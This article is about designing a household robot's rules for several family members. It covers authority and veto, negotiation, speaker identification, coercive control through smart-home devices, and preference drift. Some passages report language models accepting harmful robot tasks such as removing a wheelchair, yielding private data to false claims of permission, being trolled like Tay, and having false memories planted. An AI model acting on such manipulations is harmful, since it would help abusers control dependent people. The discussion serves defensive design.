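Children said yes more often than their parents, and the two agreed on about half the questions before answering together. Overall, their joint answers were close to the parents' own. On homework, though, the joint answers matched the child's original answer slightly more often than the parent's (44% against 38%), while on tidying a bedroom they matched the parent's much more often (64% against 20%). One mother opposed letting the robot photograph a child's face to detect confusion, but gave way when her daughter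 said it was fine if the robot was her own. Other families answered "maybe", which wasn't an option on the form.

With only six families, the percentages mean little, but the conversations show that these parents had the final say and often chose not to use it once they had heard a reason. A table of rights leaves this out. When a robot tells Leo "Your mother has to decide", it could also ask him why he wants the rule and pass his reason on to Ana.

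Giving parents power over rules also has a drawback. Citing Geeng and Roesner's *Who's In Control?* (2019), Levinson and colleagues say that home technology lets parents control children's schedules and screen time more closely. *The irony of the smart home*, based on five visits to each of 30 households over 15 months, similarly finds that connected devices let parents moderate their children more precisely, and that the devices work well only if everyone in the household accepts them. The robot could enforce Leo's bedtime to the minute every night, which no parent does, so it may be wise to let him ask for ten more minutes.

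### Whether the owner should have the last word

Ana could fairly object that she paid for the robot. In 2015 the Open Roboethics initiative, a robot ethics think tank, ran a poll on this issue. Its call for replies, *Should ownership influence the decision-making of a care robot?* (Robohub, 2015), noted that a patient, a hospital or a worried relative might have bought the robot. The 325 replies came from readers who chose to take part, so they don't represent the public.

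Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports a poll about two hypothetical patients. Emma, an alcoholic who is too frail to fetch things for herself, tells a care robot to bring her a drink against her doctor's advice. Jack, who is severely obese and has had a stroke, asks for junk food. In both cases, more than three quarters of respondents wanted the robot to obey at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half did if somebody else owned it. Almost half of those who said the robot should always obey a patient who owned it said it should never obey one who didn't. Yet when asked directly whether the robot's decision should depend on who owns it, respondents split evenly.

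So people respond to ownership in a concrete case, but many don't endorse it as a principle. The poll also concerned single requests, so neither Emma nor Jack asked for a lasting rule, and nobody else asked for one about them.

Ownership is a good reason for rules that protect the robot. For example, Ana may forbid the robot to carry coal up the cellar steps, where it could fall. Ownership is a much weaker reason for a rule about what Ruth drinks. If Ruth can walk to the cupboard, the robot's refusal to bring a drink is only a nuisance, but somebody in Emma's condition could not get the drink without the robot. The owner's wishes should therefore count for less the more a person depends on the robot.

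### The weighted sum and its limits

One way to combine several people's wishes is to add them up. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe an assistant with several *principals*, meaning people whose instructions it serves. In simplified form, the assistant chooses the action *a* that gives the largest value of

*w*₁*U*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*a*), where *a* must belong to *F*

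*U*₁(*a*) is the first person's utility, a number for how good or bad action *a* is for them, and *w*₁ is the weight the assistant gives that person. *F* is the set of permitted actions. The full version also includes each person's private information and level of authority.

Suppose Ruth's son Tom also comes on Sundays. Ana, Tom and Leo would each gain 1 from having Ruth at breakfast at eight, and Ruth would lose 2 by getting up early. With equal weights, storing the rule gives a total of 3 − 2 = 1, which is higher than the 0 from storing nothing. But if Ruth can veto rules about herself, the rule isn't in *F*, and the robot can't store it however large the total.

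Giving Ruth a larger fixed weight would not protect her from a large enough family. With three relatives who each gain 1, any weight above 1.5 reverses the result, but with *n* such relatives, her weight has to be above *n*/2. The gains and losses are also hard to measure. Ruth could say that she loses 4 and Ana could say that she gains 3, but the robot has no scale on which to check either claim.

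The robot could also move breakfast from eight o'clock to nine, when Ruth gets up anyway. The three relatives might then gain 0.8 each, and Ruth would lose nothing.

| Rule | Ana | Tom | Leo | Ruth | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wake Ruth at eight | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Serve breakfast at nine | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.4 |

The later breakfast has the highest total and gives Ruth no reason to veto it. The original sum gave the wrong answer partly because nobody had listed this option. A robot that only accepts or rejects what people propose will miss such solutions.

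### Ranking, weighting, veto and negotiation

| Method | Result for waking Ruth at eight | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking, Ana first | The robot stores the rule | Ruth loses however much she minds |
| Strict ranking, Ruth first | The robot refuses | Ruth would also run Leo's and Pavel's affairs |
| Equal weights | The robot stores the rule | Several mild wishes outweigh one serious objection |
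| Double weight for Ruth | The robot refuses | Two more relatives reverse the result |
| Veto for the affected person | The robot refuses | She can block a rule that costs her almost nothing |
| Negotiation | Breakfast at nine | It takes time and rewards whoever argues best |

A strict ranking of users is easy to build and explain, and it may be the only method fast enough for an emergency. It is too crude for everyday rules, because who should take priority depends on what the rule is about.

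The more people who can veto a rule, the fewer rules are likely to pass. If four people can each block any rule, and each independently objects to one proposal in five, only about 41% of proposals pass (0.8⁴). The rights table therefore limits vetoes over shared rooms to adult residents. If they can't agree, the room stays as it was, and the robot continues to carry out single requests.

Civit and colleagues have worked out a form of negotiation in which the robot weighs reasons instead of votes. Each argument starts with a *base score* between 0 and 1. Other arguments support or attack it, and the robot calculates its final strength from

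*E* = total strength of its supporters − total strength of its attackers

If *E* is positive, the strength is base + (1 − base) × *E*²/(1 + *E*²). Otherwise it is base − base × *E*²/(1 + *E*²).

Suppose Ana wants the robot to vacuum the living room at two every day, and this proposal starts at 0.5. Her reason, that dust makes Leo cough, has a strength of 0.6. Ruth's objection, that she naps there at two, has a strength of 0.9. *E* is then −0.3, and the proposal falls to about 0.46.

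The robot can add its observations as arguments. When Ruth is out, that fact attacks the argument about her nap. With a full strength of 1, it halves the objection's strength to 0.45, and the proposal's rises to 0.51, just above where it started. The method therefore suits decisions that the robot makes afresh each day. Anyone in the household could also look up which reasons counted. Civit and colleagues demonstrate the method in a case study where a robot mediates between a carer and the person receiving care during a frailty assessment, but they have not tried it on families.

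The weakness appears when Ana adds two more reasons of strength 0.6, perhaps that visitors come at three and that the cooker is off at two. *E* rises to 0.9 and the proposal to 0.72, although Ruth minds as much as before. Civit and colleagues consider this a virtue called open-mindedness, meaning that any argument can approach full strength with enough support. That may be acceptable for shared rooms. For rules about one person, it would let a fluent relative persuade the robot despite that person's objection, so the robot has to check for a veto before it weighs the arguments.

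The robot should first check whether the speaker may set the rule. If the rule is about another adult, it should then ask that person. If that person says no, the robot should look for a version that everybody can accept, comparing totals only among versions that nobody entitled to a veto has rejected. Rules that people set separately can still clash later. Zaidi, Yang and colleagues study this problem in smart homes in *A User-Centric Evaluation of Smart Home Resolution Approaches for Conflicts Between Routines*. A person entitled to set a rule may also use it to harm someone, so the robot needs a separate check for harm.

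### How well language models follow an order of authority

A maker could write the rights table into the planner's prompt and rely on the model to apply it. Yang and colleagues tested something close to this on 26 models with Muses-Bench, a set of scenarios in which one assistant serves several people. In the most relevant part, a chief executive might tell the assistant to halt a project and draft an announcement, while an engineer tells it to continue and post updates on a personal blog. The assistant must choose which instructions to follow based on each person's authority and the company's overall aim, and then carry them out.

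The *selection score* runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the model accepts an instruction it should refuse or refuses one it should accept. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 97.3. *Execution accuracy*, which measures whether the model then does what the accepted instructions require, fell for nearly every model when people's requests conflicted.

| Model | Accuracy when requests agree | Accuracy when they conflict |
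|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 94.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.4% | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64% | 50% |

The best models lose little, and newer ones may lose less. But a household robot may run a small model, and the small models tested did much worse.

Yang and colleagues also tried two remedies on older models. They first gave four models a verified list of everyone's role and authority, and a procedure for resolving conflicts. Qwen3-30B improved by 7.3 points, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse by 5.8, and the other two showed no clear change. They then filtered the requests so that the models saw only those from the people with the most authority. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 15.3 points but didn't clearly help Qwen3-30B. They also tested giving the highest authority to people with junior job titles. Claude Sonnet 4.5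 lost 6.7 points, which suggests that it relied partly on the titles. A planner that did the same might defer to "the carer" or "the account holder" over Ruth, regardless of the table of rights.

Negotiation is harder still. In another part of the benchmark, the assistant had to find a meeting time that suited everyone, and the best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 80.1% of cases. When Yang and colleagues had one organiser give the same constraints on behalf of all the participants, success rose by 15 to 32 points for the four models they tried. Much of the difficulty seems to come from keeping track of several people who each speak for themselves, which a robot at a family breakfast would also have to do.

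False claims of permission are also a problem. Leo, for example, might tell the robot that Grandma said he could do something when she hadn't. When people without access tried to get confidential information, sometimes by claiming an authorisation they didn't have, Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth.

All of these scenarios take place in offices, where everybody has a rank. Yang and colleagues gave each role a fixed authority level, from 1 for an intern to 9 or 10 for an executive, and no family has such a scale. They say they fixed the hierarchy for their test and don't recommend it for real use. There, they want authority to come from an explicit policy based on ownership, delegation and consent, and people to be able to contest the assistant's decisions.

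The companies behind the models rank whose instructions take priority, but they don't rank the members of a household. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, generally gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to operators, the businesses that build products on the model, and then to users. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly puts the company's own rules above a developer's instructions, and a developer's above a user's. In a home robot, the maker would be the operator or developer, and Ruth, Ana, Leo and Pavel would all be users. Anthropic's constitution lets the operator specify which users have authority over what. Neither ranking settles whether Ana may have her mother woken at eight, so the robot's maker has to decide.

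As with the five classes, the maker should enforce that answer outside the planner where possible. The planner can work out that Ana has proposed a rule about Ruth. The program that writes to memory can then check the table and wait for Ruth to agree.

### When the robot is unsure who spoke

These rules depend on the robot being able to tell Ana from Ruth. To recognise speakers, the system usually records each person saying a few sentences during set-up and turns the recordings into a list of numbers that describes their voice. It does the same with every new instruction and compares the result with each list on file. If the nearest one is close enough, it names that person, and otherwise it treats the speaker as unknown. A strict threshold may stop it from recognising Ruth when she has a cold, but a loose one may cause it to mistake a daughter for her mother.

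He and colleagues noted in 2018 that voice assistants identified speakers by voice to personalise answers, not for security, because background noise and recordings can defeat the technique. The speaker may not even be in the room. They cite a Burger King television advertisement that set off Google's assistants in viewers' homes and an episode of *South Park* that filled viewers' Amazon shopping carts.

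Other evidence can help identify the speaker. *OmniSmartHome* (2026), a test for smart-home assistants, pairs each spoken request with a view of the room and directional sound, so the assistant can use cues such as gestures and the user's identity. Suppose "Wake me at eight on Sundays" fits Ruth's voice three times as well as Ana's. If both women are in the kitchen and equally likely to speak, the chance that it was Ruth is 75%, but that rises to close to 100% if the camera shows that Ana left an hour ago.

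The robot must combine its uncertainty about who spoke with its uncertainty about whether the instruction was meant to last. If it is 98% sure that this is a standing instruction but only 75% sure that it came from Ruth, the chance that she wants this rule is about 74%. Using the earlier figures for Ruth's breakfast, the robot should ask when the chance is between 50% and 95%. Here it could ask "Every Sunday, Ruth?" to check both who spoke and whether the instruction should last.

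If the robot can't tell who gave an instruction and can't ask, it should assume the instruction came from whichever plausible speaker has the least authority to set the rule. Safety restrictions, such as the ban on nuts, are an exception. If everyone who might have spoken could set the rule, it doesn't matter who did.

| An uncertain voice tells the robot | What it does now | What it stores |
|---|---|---|
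| "Leave the hall light on every night." | Leaves it on tonight | Nothing until Ruth confirms |
| "No sugar in my tea from now on." | Leaves the sugar out of this cup | Nothing until it knows whose tea it is |
| "I'm allergic to nuts." | Keeps nuts away from everyone who might have spoken | The same restriction, until it knows who spoke |
| "Forget Ruth's rule about the hall light." | Tells the speaker that Ruth has to confirm | The old rule stays |

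The robot needs an *origin record* for each request awaiting confirmation, showing who said what, when and in what situation. In this case, the record would mark the speaker as unknown and list the likely candidates. The robot should keep the record where the planner can't read it, so that an unconfirmed request doesn't take effect. The next time the robot recognises Ruth with confidence, it can mention the request and ask whether it was hers.

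## Recognising instructions used against another member of the household

On Tuesday, Leo tells the robot, "Grandma says she doesn't want visitors any more." He may be right, but he may also have misheard his grandmother, Ruth, or Ana may have told him to say it. If the robot saves this as Ruth's preference, it will turn Ruth's sister away on Friday, when Leo is at school and Ana is at work, and Ruth won't know why nobody visits.

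Someone who wants to isolate Ruth with one-off commands has to give a new one each time, but a stored rule keeps working while the person who set it is away, and after a few weeks nobody may remember who that was. *Same violence, different answer* (2026), a study of how AI systems respond to abuse, describes coercive control as sustained surveillance, isolation and rule-setting that wears down a person's freedom of action. A robot that stores rules about people could help an abuser with all three. *Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control*, a page from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, says victims often find this abuse especially hard to escape when it involves technology, because it can reach them anywhere.

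Ana can't set rules about her mother, Ruth, without Ruth's agreement, and nobody may permanently restrict another adult's contacts, so the robot would refuse an open order from Ana to restrict Ruth's. Instructions that seem to come from Ruth herself, or from nobody in particular, are harder to judge.

### How one person's rule can pass for another's

Leo's message is second-hand, and memory systems handle such messages badly. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents 541 test cases in which a user's stored memories conflict and nothing stored resolves the conflict. In 227 of them, the sources disagree. When memory systems wrote their own notes from the conversations, the notes often kept the topic but not the source of each claim. Even with complete notes, models were better at noticing a conflict than at asking the question that would resolve it.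 A robot in Ruth's flat could easily save "Leo says Ruth doesn't want visitors" as "Ruth: no visitors". It should record that the claim came from Leo and change nothing until Ruth confirms it.

Ana could also keep asking. Each repetition is evidence that Ana wants a lasting rule, but little evidence of what Ruth wants. Suppose the robot starts with a 10% chance that Ruth wants no visitors, and Ana is twice as likely to report this if it is true as if it is false. One report raises the chance to 18%. If the robot treats five reports as independent, the chance rises to 78%, although the last four show little more than Ana's persistence.

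Corrections are just as easy to fake. If a robot learned from corrections, as PAHF does, and took people's word for who they are, as CarryOn does, anyone could say "It's Ruth, and I didn't like having the phone at lunch" and change Ruth's file.

Chatbot makers faced this problem years ago. In March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Within a day users had it posting racist messages, and Microsoft took it down. In 2022 researchers at Meta compared ways for a chatbot to learn from a public that includes trolls, and found that judging each user by all their messages worked better than judging each message separately. A year later, Meta trained a new version of its chatbot on public feedback, and found that people preferred it to its predecessor and that it gave safer answers.

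This remedy works less well in a home. Trolls tend to misbehave often, but Ana may give 200 sensible instructions about shopping and one about her mother's phone. The trust she earns on shopping shouldn't carry over to rules about other people. Outsiders can also plant false memories in an assistant, which is another reason to store rules only from people the robot can identify.

As administrator, Ana may not need to talk to the robot. Suppose Ruth has asked it to remind her to ring her sister on Sundays, and Ana deletes the rule in the app. When no reminder comes on Sunday, Ruth may conclude that she never asked for one.

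An online experiment suggests that many people would trust a robot over their own memory. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) asked 176 people to imagine being the user in a video of a family healthcare robot. The robot told the user to take medicine at four o'clock, but the user remembered five. Of the participants who chose one of the two times, 113 chose the robot's and 53 chose the one the user remembered.

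For half the participants, the robot simply stated the time. For the other half, it also explained that the schedule had changed, and mentioned an iPad and the family's shared account. The explanation altered whom people blamed:

| Most likely reason for the mismatch | Robot only states the time | Robot shows the change |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own mistake | 50% | 22% |
| Somebody else changed the information | 5% | 35% |

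It made no significant difference to when they would take the medicine. A record of changes can therefore keep Ruth from doubting herself, but it may not stop her from following a rule that somebody has tampered with. The robot should keep her old rule in force until she confirms the change.

Children stretch permissions without meaning any harm. Ana lets Leo watch television for half an hour after homework. On Wednesday he tells the robot, "I'm allowed television after homework," and on Friday, "I'm allowed television." If the robot overwrites its entry each time, Leo has removed both the time limit and the homework condition. The robot should compare each new version with what Ana originally said, and ask her about any version that allows more.

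### What abusers do with smart-home devices

There is little evidence of people using home robots to abuse others, because the robots are so new. *(Re-)Thinking Who, What and How in HRI*, a publication list by the robotics researcher Katie Winkle, includes a 2024 paper on how abusers might use robots. There is more evidence about connected devices. *Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?* (Alshehri and Ben Salem, 2020) reviews earlier research and argues that smart homes make abuse more effective and less risky for the abuser, because the devices give their owner so much power over a partner in the same home.

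*It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail* (Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed accounts. It covers 39 cases, drawn from interviews with three survivors and 17 people who support victims of partner violence in the United States. Some abusers hid cameras or trackers. Others used devices the victim knew about, often ones the couple had bought for a good reason, such as watching a child or a pet. Five of the 20 participants described abusers who used the logs of alarms, garage doors or motion-activated lights to work out when someone left or came home. Other abusers flickered the lights, changed the heating or locked a partner out.

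Victims often couldn't prove any of this. One was sure her partner was harassing her through the thermostat, but the device didn't show who had changed the temperature. One doorbell logged each live viewing, but anyone with access to the doorbell could delete the log. Some abusers kept access after moving out. When one survivor tried to remove a former partner from a doorbell camera, Amazon said this would require the partner's password.

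Abusers often use ordinary features of technology. *Digital abuse by partners and family members* (2026), an article from the news site anoni.net, reports a German survey of 175 professionals at women's shelters and advice centres. They estimated that about half of the women they had seen in the previous four weeks had faced abuse involving technology. For every 100 consultations about such abuse, they mentioned signing in to the victim's accounts or using her phone 91 times, Bluetooth trackers six times and secret monitoring apps three times. The most common single method was linking her messaging app to the abuser's computer, a normal feature that takes a moment to set up and then runs unnoticed, much like a stored rule. The figures are estimates, and professionals interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply.

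*Ex-Husband Allegedly Used Amazon Alexa to Spy on Former Wife* (Tech Times UK, November 2026) reported that a Washington State appeals court had upheld a five-year protection order against a man whose former wife said he had monitored her through Alexa, her email and her finances.

None of this evidence is specifically about older people whose children or carers abuse them, so applying it to Ruth is an inference. Her position may be worse in one way, because a partner can sometimes leave, while Ruth already lives in her own flat and may depend on Ana for shopping, money and the robot itself.

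### Whether a language model notices the harm

*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Hundt, Azeem and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a robot's language model would recognise a cruel instruction. The researchers told each of four chatbots available in December 2023 that it controlled a robot with arms, and asked it to rate a list of tasks as acceptable or unacceptable. The list included 31 harmful tasks, from theft to domestic abuse.

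HuggingChat accepted ten of the harmful tasks, ChatGPT eight, Gemini three and Copilot one. The only task all four accepted was removing a mobility aid, such as a wheelchair, from the person who uses it. The prompt didn't say the person had agreed to this, and without the aid they may be unable to leave the room.

The chatbots also reacted more to labels than to actions. All four rejected "sexual predation", but two accepted photographing a shower room every 15 minutes, which is a standing instruction. Each chatbot rated the list for acceptability only once, so the exact counts mean little. Still, a relative who wants to control Ruth won't label the instruction as abuse. They will describe an action that sounds like tidying, such as "Always put the walking frame in the cupboard after lunch".

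These chatbots are now old. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, October 2026) tested seven recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but didn't repeat the mobility-aid task. Four of its five tasks sound harmless until one recognises the object, such as putting a can on a burner when the can holds compressed air.

The models refused 73% of the time when a user asked in text how to do these things. When they controlled a simulated robot, they refused only 18–25% of the time, depending on how they gave it commands. On a real robot, six of the models refused in 18% of 612 trials in which they controlled the position of the grippers. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the real robot. Hundt and colleagues collected chatbots' opinions of instructions, which may therefore make the chatbots look safer than they would be in control of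 a robot.

Only 12 of 214 refusals on the real robot came after the task had started. Sun and colleagues suggest that models check for harm at the start and rarely again. With a stored rule, that check may have happened weeks earlier, when the walking frame was still a spare.

The closest test to Ruth's situation took place in a simulated hospital room. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models on 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or refusing water to a patient who speaks a foreign language. On average, 54% of a model's responses violated medical ethics. The median was 24% for proprietary models and 73% for models with downloadable weights, which a robot maker might prefer because they can run on the robot itself. The models had more trouble refusing instructions that sounded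 plausible than openly destructive ones. Reminding the least safe models to behave responsibly helped only modestly.

Every instruction in that study started a new session, so it didn't test what happens when a model stores a harmful rule one day and applies it on another. A maker can have the robot check, before storing a rule, whether the rule changes what another person can reach or whom they can contact, which is simpler than judging whether the rule is cruel. CarryOn already lists the objects each person owns. If the walking frame is on Ruth's list, a rule about moving it needs Ruth's agreement, even if the rule sounds like ordinary tidying.

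### Four defences and the people they fail

The most direct defence is to ask the affected person. The robot should wait until Ana is out of the room and choose words that don't suggest an answer. "Would you like visitors this month?" is better than "You don't want visitors, do you?" Asking this way catches mishearing and most lies, but it fails anyone who is too frightened to object. *Same violence, different answer* gives the invented case of a woman who no longer objects when her partner insists on constantly tracking where she is. Instead, she has an AI assistant draft an apology to him in which she promises to leave location sharing on. If a robot asked her in private whether she wanted to share her location, she might well say yes.

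Asking also doesn't work with people who can't follow the question, and it can itself become pressure. If Ruth says no, the robot shouldn't repeat the proposal for perhaps a month, unless she brings it up. Ana also shouldn't be able to read the conversation afterwards in the administrator's app.

Another defence is to count people instead of repetitions. Under this rule, Ana's five reports in the earlier calculation would leave the chance that Ruth wants no visitors at 18%. If Tom and Pavel separately said the same, it would rise to 47%. But both of them may have heard it from Ana, in which case the robot has counted one source three times. The method also fails a person whose only regular visitor is honest. If Pavel says every day that Ruth is cold in the mornings, his five reports count as one, and she stays cold. The robot should therefore use the count to decide when to ask Ruth, never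 as a substitute for her answer.

Telling everyone affected by a change makes it harder to hide a rule, but it can endanger a victim. Stephenson and colleagues heard of abusers who noticed that a camera or tracker had stopped working and then confronted the victim or planted another. After police helped one woman remove a tracker from her car, she went on to find more than ten over several months. Another survivor turned off the home alarm's notifications before leaving so that the partner would be slower to notice. Announcing that change to the whole household might have revealed the escape. For the same reason, the Coalition Against Stalkerware, cited in *Digital abuse by partners and family members*, advises people to make a safety plan before they remove monitoring software.

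To reduce this danger, the robot should always tell Ruth about a rule concerning her, but it shouldn't automatically tell Ana when Ruth ends one. This can leave honest relatives uninformed. If Ruth had agreed to a nightly check for falls and then cancels it, Ana may go on believing that the robot is checking. The robot can ask Ruth whether it may tell Ana, but Ruth may refuse. It also shouldn't lie if Ana asks, and even the reply "Ruth can tell you about her own settings" may hint at the change and make Ana angry. An abuser who lives in the home will probably notice the change anyway.

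Finally, the robot can delay a new rule for a day, which gives Ruth time to think again after Ana has gone home. A delay won't stop a patient person, and it does little for someone who will have forgotten the conversation by morning. Delaying every rule would do harm, because a woman who wants to end her partner's remote access tonight can't wait until tomorrow. The delay should apply only to rules that people propose for others.

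| Change | Whom the robot tells | When the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth sets a rule about herself | Nobody else | At once |
| Ana proposes a rule about Ruth | Ruth, in private | A day after Ruth agrees |
| Ruth withdraws a rule that Ana proposed | Nobody else, unless Ruth wants it to | At once |
| Ana tries to delete one of Ruth's rules | Ruth, in private | Only if Ruth agrees |

Stephenson and colleagues go further and propose that everyone who lives in a home should be able to control any device that can monitor or control the home, and that nobody who has moved out should, with exceptions for children and guests. This would solve the problem of the former partner's doorbell. It wouldn't help a victim who still lives with the abuser, since both would have equal control. They also want devices to keep undeletable logs of who did what, but warn that abusers could use these logs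 for surveillance. Ruth should be able to see who changed her rules, but Ana doesn't need a list of everything her mother asked for.

### Where a parent's or carer's authority ends

Most second-hand reports are true, and most families would be insulted if a robot treated them as suspects. If Pavel tells the robot that Ruth would like her tea earlier, she probably told him so. None of the four defences requires the robot to judge anyone's motives, and its questions should sound like ordinary household questions.

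Parents may also ask the robot what a child has been doing, a request that could be abusive if one adult made it about another. In one scenario, Levinson and colleagues asked families whether the robot may tell a girl's parents, if they ask, that she ate an extra biscuit. A parent who asks that is supervising a child in the usual way, even if the child would rather keep it secret.

A parent's authority over a child does not extend to monitoring other adults or cutting the child off from help. Suppose Ana has separated from Leo's father. The robot should refuse to store "Tell me whatever Leo says to his dad on the phone" because, although it is framed as a rule about Leo, it would make the robot monitor his father. It should also refuse "Never let Leo ring anyone but me", because Leo would have nobody to call if Ana were the problem. Ana may have a good reason to limit Leo's contact with a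 particular person, such as a court order, and she can register it in the same way that a representative registers their authority.

With carers, the robot should distinguish organising a need from using it as leverage. Pavel can propose that Ruth has her bath at ten and lunch at noon, but "No lunch until she's had her bath" makes food depend on obedience. Fasting before a blood test also delays food, but it has a medical reason that Ruth can be told and ends the same morning. A useful test is whether Pavel would be willing to explain the rule in front of Ruth, although some controlling people are open about such rules.

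Coercive control is a pattern, so a robot that examines rules one at a time can miss it. Ana might propose that visitors come only on Sundays, that the phone stays in the hall and that the post goes to her first, and Ruth might agree to each rule. By reviewing all of Ana's proposed rules for Ruth together, the robot can notice that they leave Ruth with very little contact. But a devoted daughter whose mother has dementia might propose the same three rules, so the list doesn't justify an accusation or an automatic report to the authorities. The robot can decline to store more such rules until someone independent, such as Ruth's doctor or a social worker, has spoken to her. It can also tell Ruth in private whom she could call, and put the phone within her reach.

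## Telling a lasting change from a passing phase

A rule that Ruth set freely can still stop suiting her. The robot has brought her coffee every morning since it arrived. One week, she asks for tea instead every morning from Monday to Thursday. The robot has to decide what to do with the line "morning drink: coffee" in her profile.

*Preference drift* is a change over time in what a person wants, or in what the robot believes the person wants. The two changes can differ. If Ruth wants tea only because she has a cold, and the robot permanently replaces "coffee" with "tea", it will still believe she wants tea after she recovers and wants coffee again.

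### Why three days of tea prove little

The tea could be *noise*, meaning Ruth's taste hasn't changed and she sometimes has tea for no particular reason. It could be a *phase*, a real change that will end by itself. Or it could be a *lasting change*, because she has gone off coffee.

Some invented numbers show how far the robot can tell these apart. Before Ruth speaks on that Monday, the robot puts the chance that her routine is unchanged at 94%, that a phase is starting at 5%, and that a lasting change is starting at 1%. Under the old routine she has tea one morning in ten. In a phase or after a lasting change she has it every morning. A phase ends with probability 1/7 each day, so it lasts about a week on average. If she is still asking for tea *n* days after the switch, the explanations have these weights:

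- noise: 94 × (1/10)ⁿ⁺¹
- phase: 5 × (6/7)ⁿ
- lasting change: 1

Dividing each weight by the total gives the probabilities.

| Days since the switch | Noise | Phase | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 32% | 6% |
| 1 | 15% | 69% | 16% |
| 3 | under 1% | 76% | 24% |
| 7 | 0% | 63% | 37% |
| 14 | 0% | 37% | 63% |
| 21 | 0% | 16% | 84% |
| 30 | 0% | 5% | 95% |

By Thursday, the robot can rule out noise, but a phase is still about three times as likely as a lasting change. The two become equally likely between the tenth and eleventh days. A phase has only a 4% chance of lasting 21 days, so by then a lasting change is about five times as likely as a phase.

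Only elapsed time separates a passing phase from a lasting change, because five requests for tea in one week may all come from the same cold. If Ruth drinks five cups a day, the robot has 20 observations by Thursday instead of four. The extra observations rule out noise sooner, but a phase and a lasting change both predict tea every time, so the odds between them stay at three to one.

The result depends heavily on how long phases last. If phases caused by a broken wrist average 30 days, the robot has to wait about 95 days to reach the same five-to-one odds. It usually can't identify the kind of phase. If half of Ruth's phases average a week and half average two months, then after 21 days a phase is still nearly twice as likely as a lasting change. A maker who picks one waiting time for all rules will get many of them wrong.

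If the robot knows the reason for a change, it may be able to tell much sooner whether the change will last. If Ruth still wants tea a week after her cold clears up, the cold no longer explains it. The robot can also ask, "Is that just while you've got the cold?" She may not know yet, but she will at least notice when the cold is over.

The robot doesn't have to decide right away whether a change will last. On Thursday, the tea routine has an 89% chance of holding the next day but only about a 25% chance of holding in a month. The robot should therefore bring tea on Friday and keep the coffee rule stored. It needs to consider the longer term only before steps that are hard to reverse, such as cancelling the coffee order or erasing the old rule. The robot's own behaviour can also prolong a phase, since someone who finds tea on the table every morning will often drink it.

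### Refusals that mean "not so soon"

Some changes in what a person wants are part of a stable taste. A person who likes fish may not want it two days running, and a robot that treats each refusal as a change of mind will misread them. Baraka and Veloso (2015) studied this problem in *Adaptive interaction of persistent robots to user temporal preferences*. Their mobile service robot, CoBot, showed people light animations and received a rating after each encounter. They gave it three models of how a user's ratings might change over time, which allowed for boredom and a taste for surprise, and an algorithm to learn the details for each person.

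More recent work concerns ElliQ, a commercial home robot for older people that can suggest about 150 activities, from conversations and games to health check-ins. In *Learning User Boredom Constraints in Sequential Recommender Systems*, Zvi and Kaminka describe a user's response to each activity with two numbers, a boredom threshold and a preference. In their model, the user always refuses until enough time has passed since the last suggestion, and after that accepts with a fixed probability.

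Suppose Ruth enjoys drawing and says yes nine times in ten if the robot hasn't suggested it for two days. A robot that suggests drawing every morning never waits long enough, so after the first day she refuses every time and the robot concludes that she no longer likes it. Zvi and Kaminka's algorithm avoids this mistake by first trying different gaps to narrow down how long the robot must wait before the person starts accepting, and then estimating how much the person likes the activity.

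In a trial with 34 ElliQ users, a learning algorithm that stayed within limits on repetition raised the share of accepted suggestions from 61% after two weeks to 68.9% after eight. The robot's existing method reached 64.7%. The company had set the same limits for every user. Zvi and Kaminka tested personal thresholds only in a simulator based on 117 user profiles, where they led to longer sessions than standard methods did. One simple part of this approach is still worth copying. The robot can record when it last offered something and not count a refusal the next day as lasting dislike.

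### What a robot remembers when an illness returns

Ruth's cold will end, but she may have another next winter, and a robot with a good memory would then remember the tea. In *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, Wang and Srivastava (2026) tested this kind of memory in simulated households where one resident falls ill, recovers and falls ill again.

Each household has two or three residents, eight or nine rooms and 76 to 104 objects, which the residents move around during the day. Everyone follows a normal routine for the first 13 days. Then one resident is ill at home for ten days, and their things turn up in different places. A drinking glass, for example, is more likely to be on the bedroom nightstand than in the kitchen. The normal routine resumes on day 24. In a longer version of the test, the same person falls ill again on day 32.

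The robot has to find requested objects by looking in up to three rooms. It records every object it sees and who is in the room, but nobody tells it when someone is ill. Wang and Srivastava compared five kinds of memory. The simplest uses no language model. It lists every room where the robot has seen each object, most recent sighting first, and the robot searches in that order. In two others, a language model writes notes about the household every night and has only those notes to use the next day. One keeps notes with conditions attached, and the other keeps a playbook that the model revises and merges. The last two give the model the history of sightings, one with the model's own notes and one without.

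| What the robot could use | Right room first | Found within three rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Sightings and notes | 85.6% | 96.6% |
| Sightings only | 85.2% | 95.9% |
| Simple list of rooms | 82.1% | 95.0% |
| Notes with conditions | 77.0% | 86.9% |
| Playbook | 76.0% | 85.3% |

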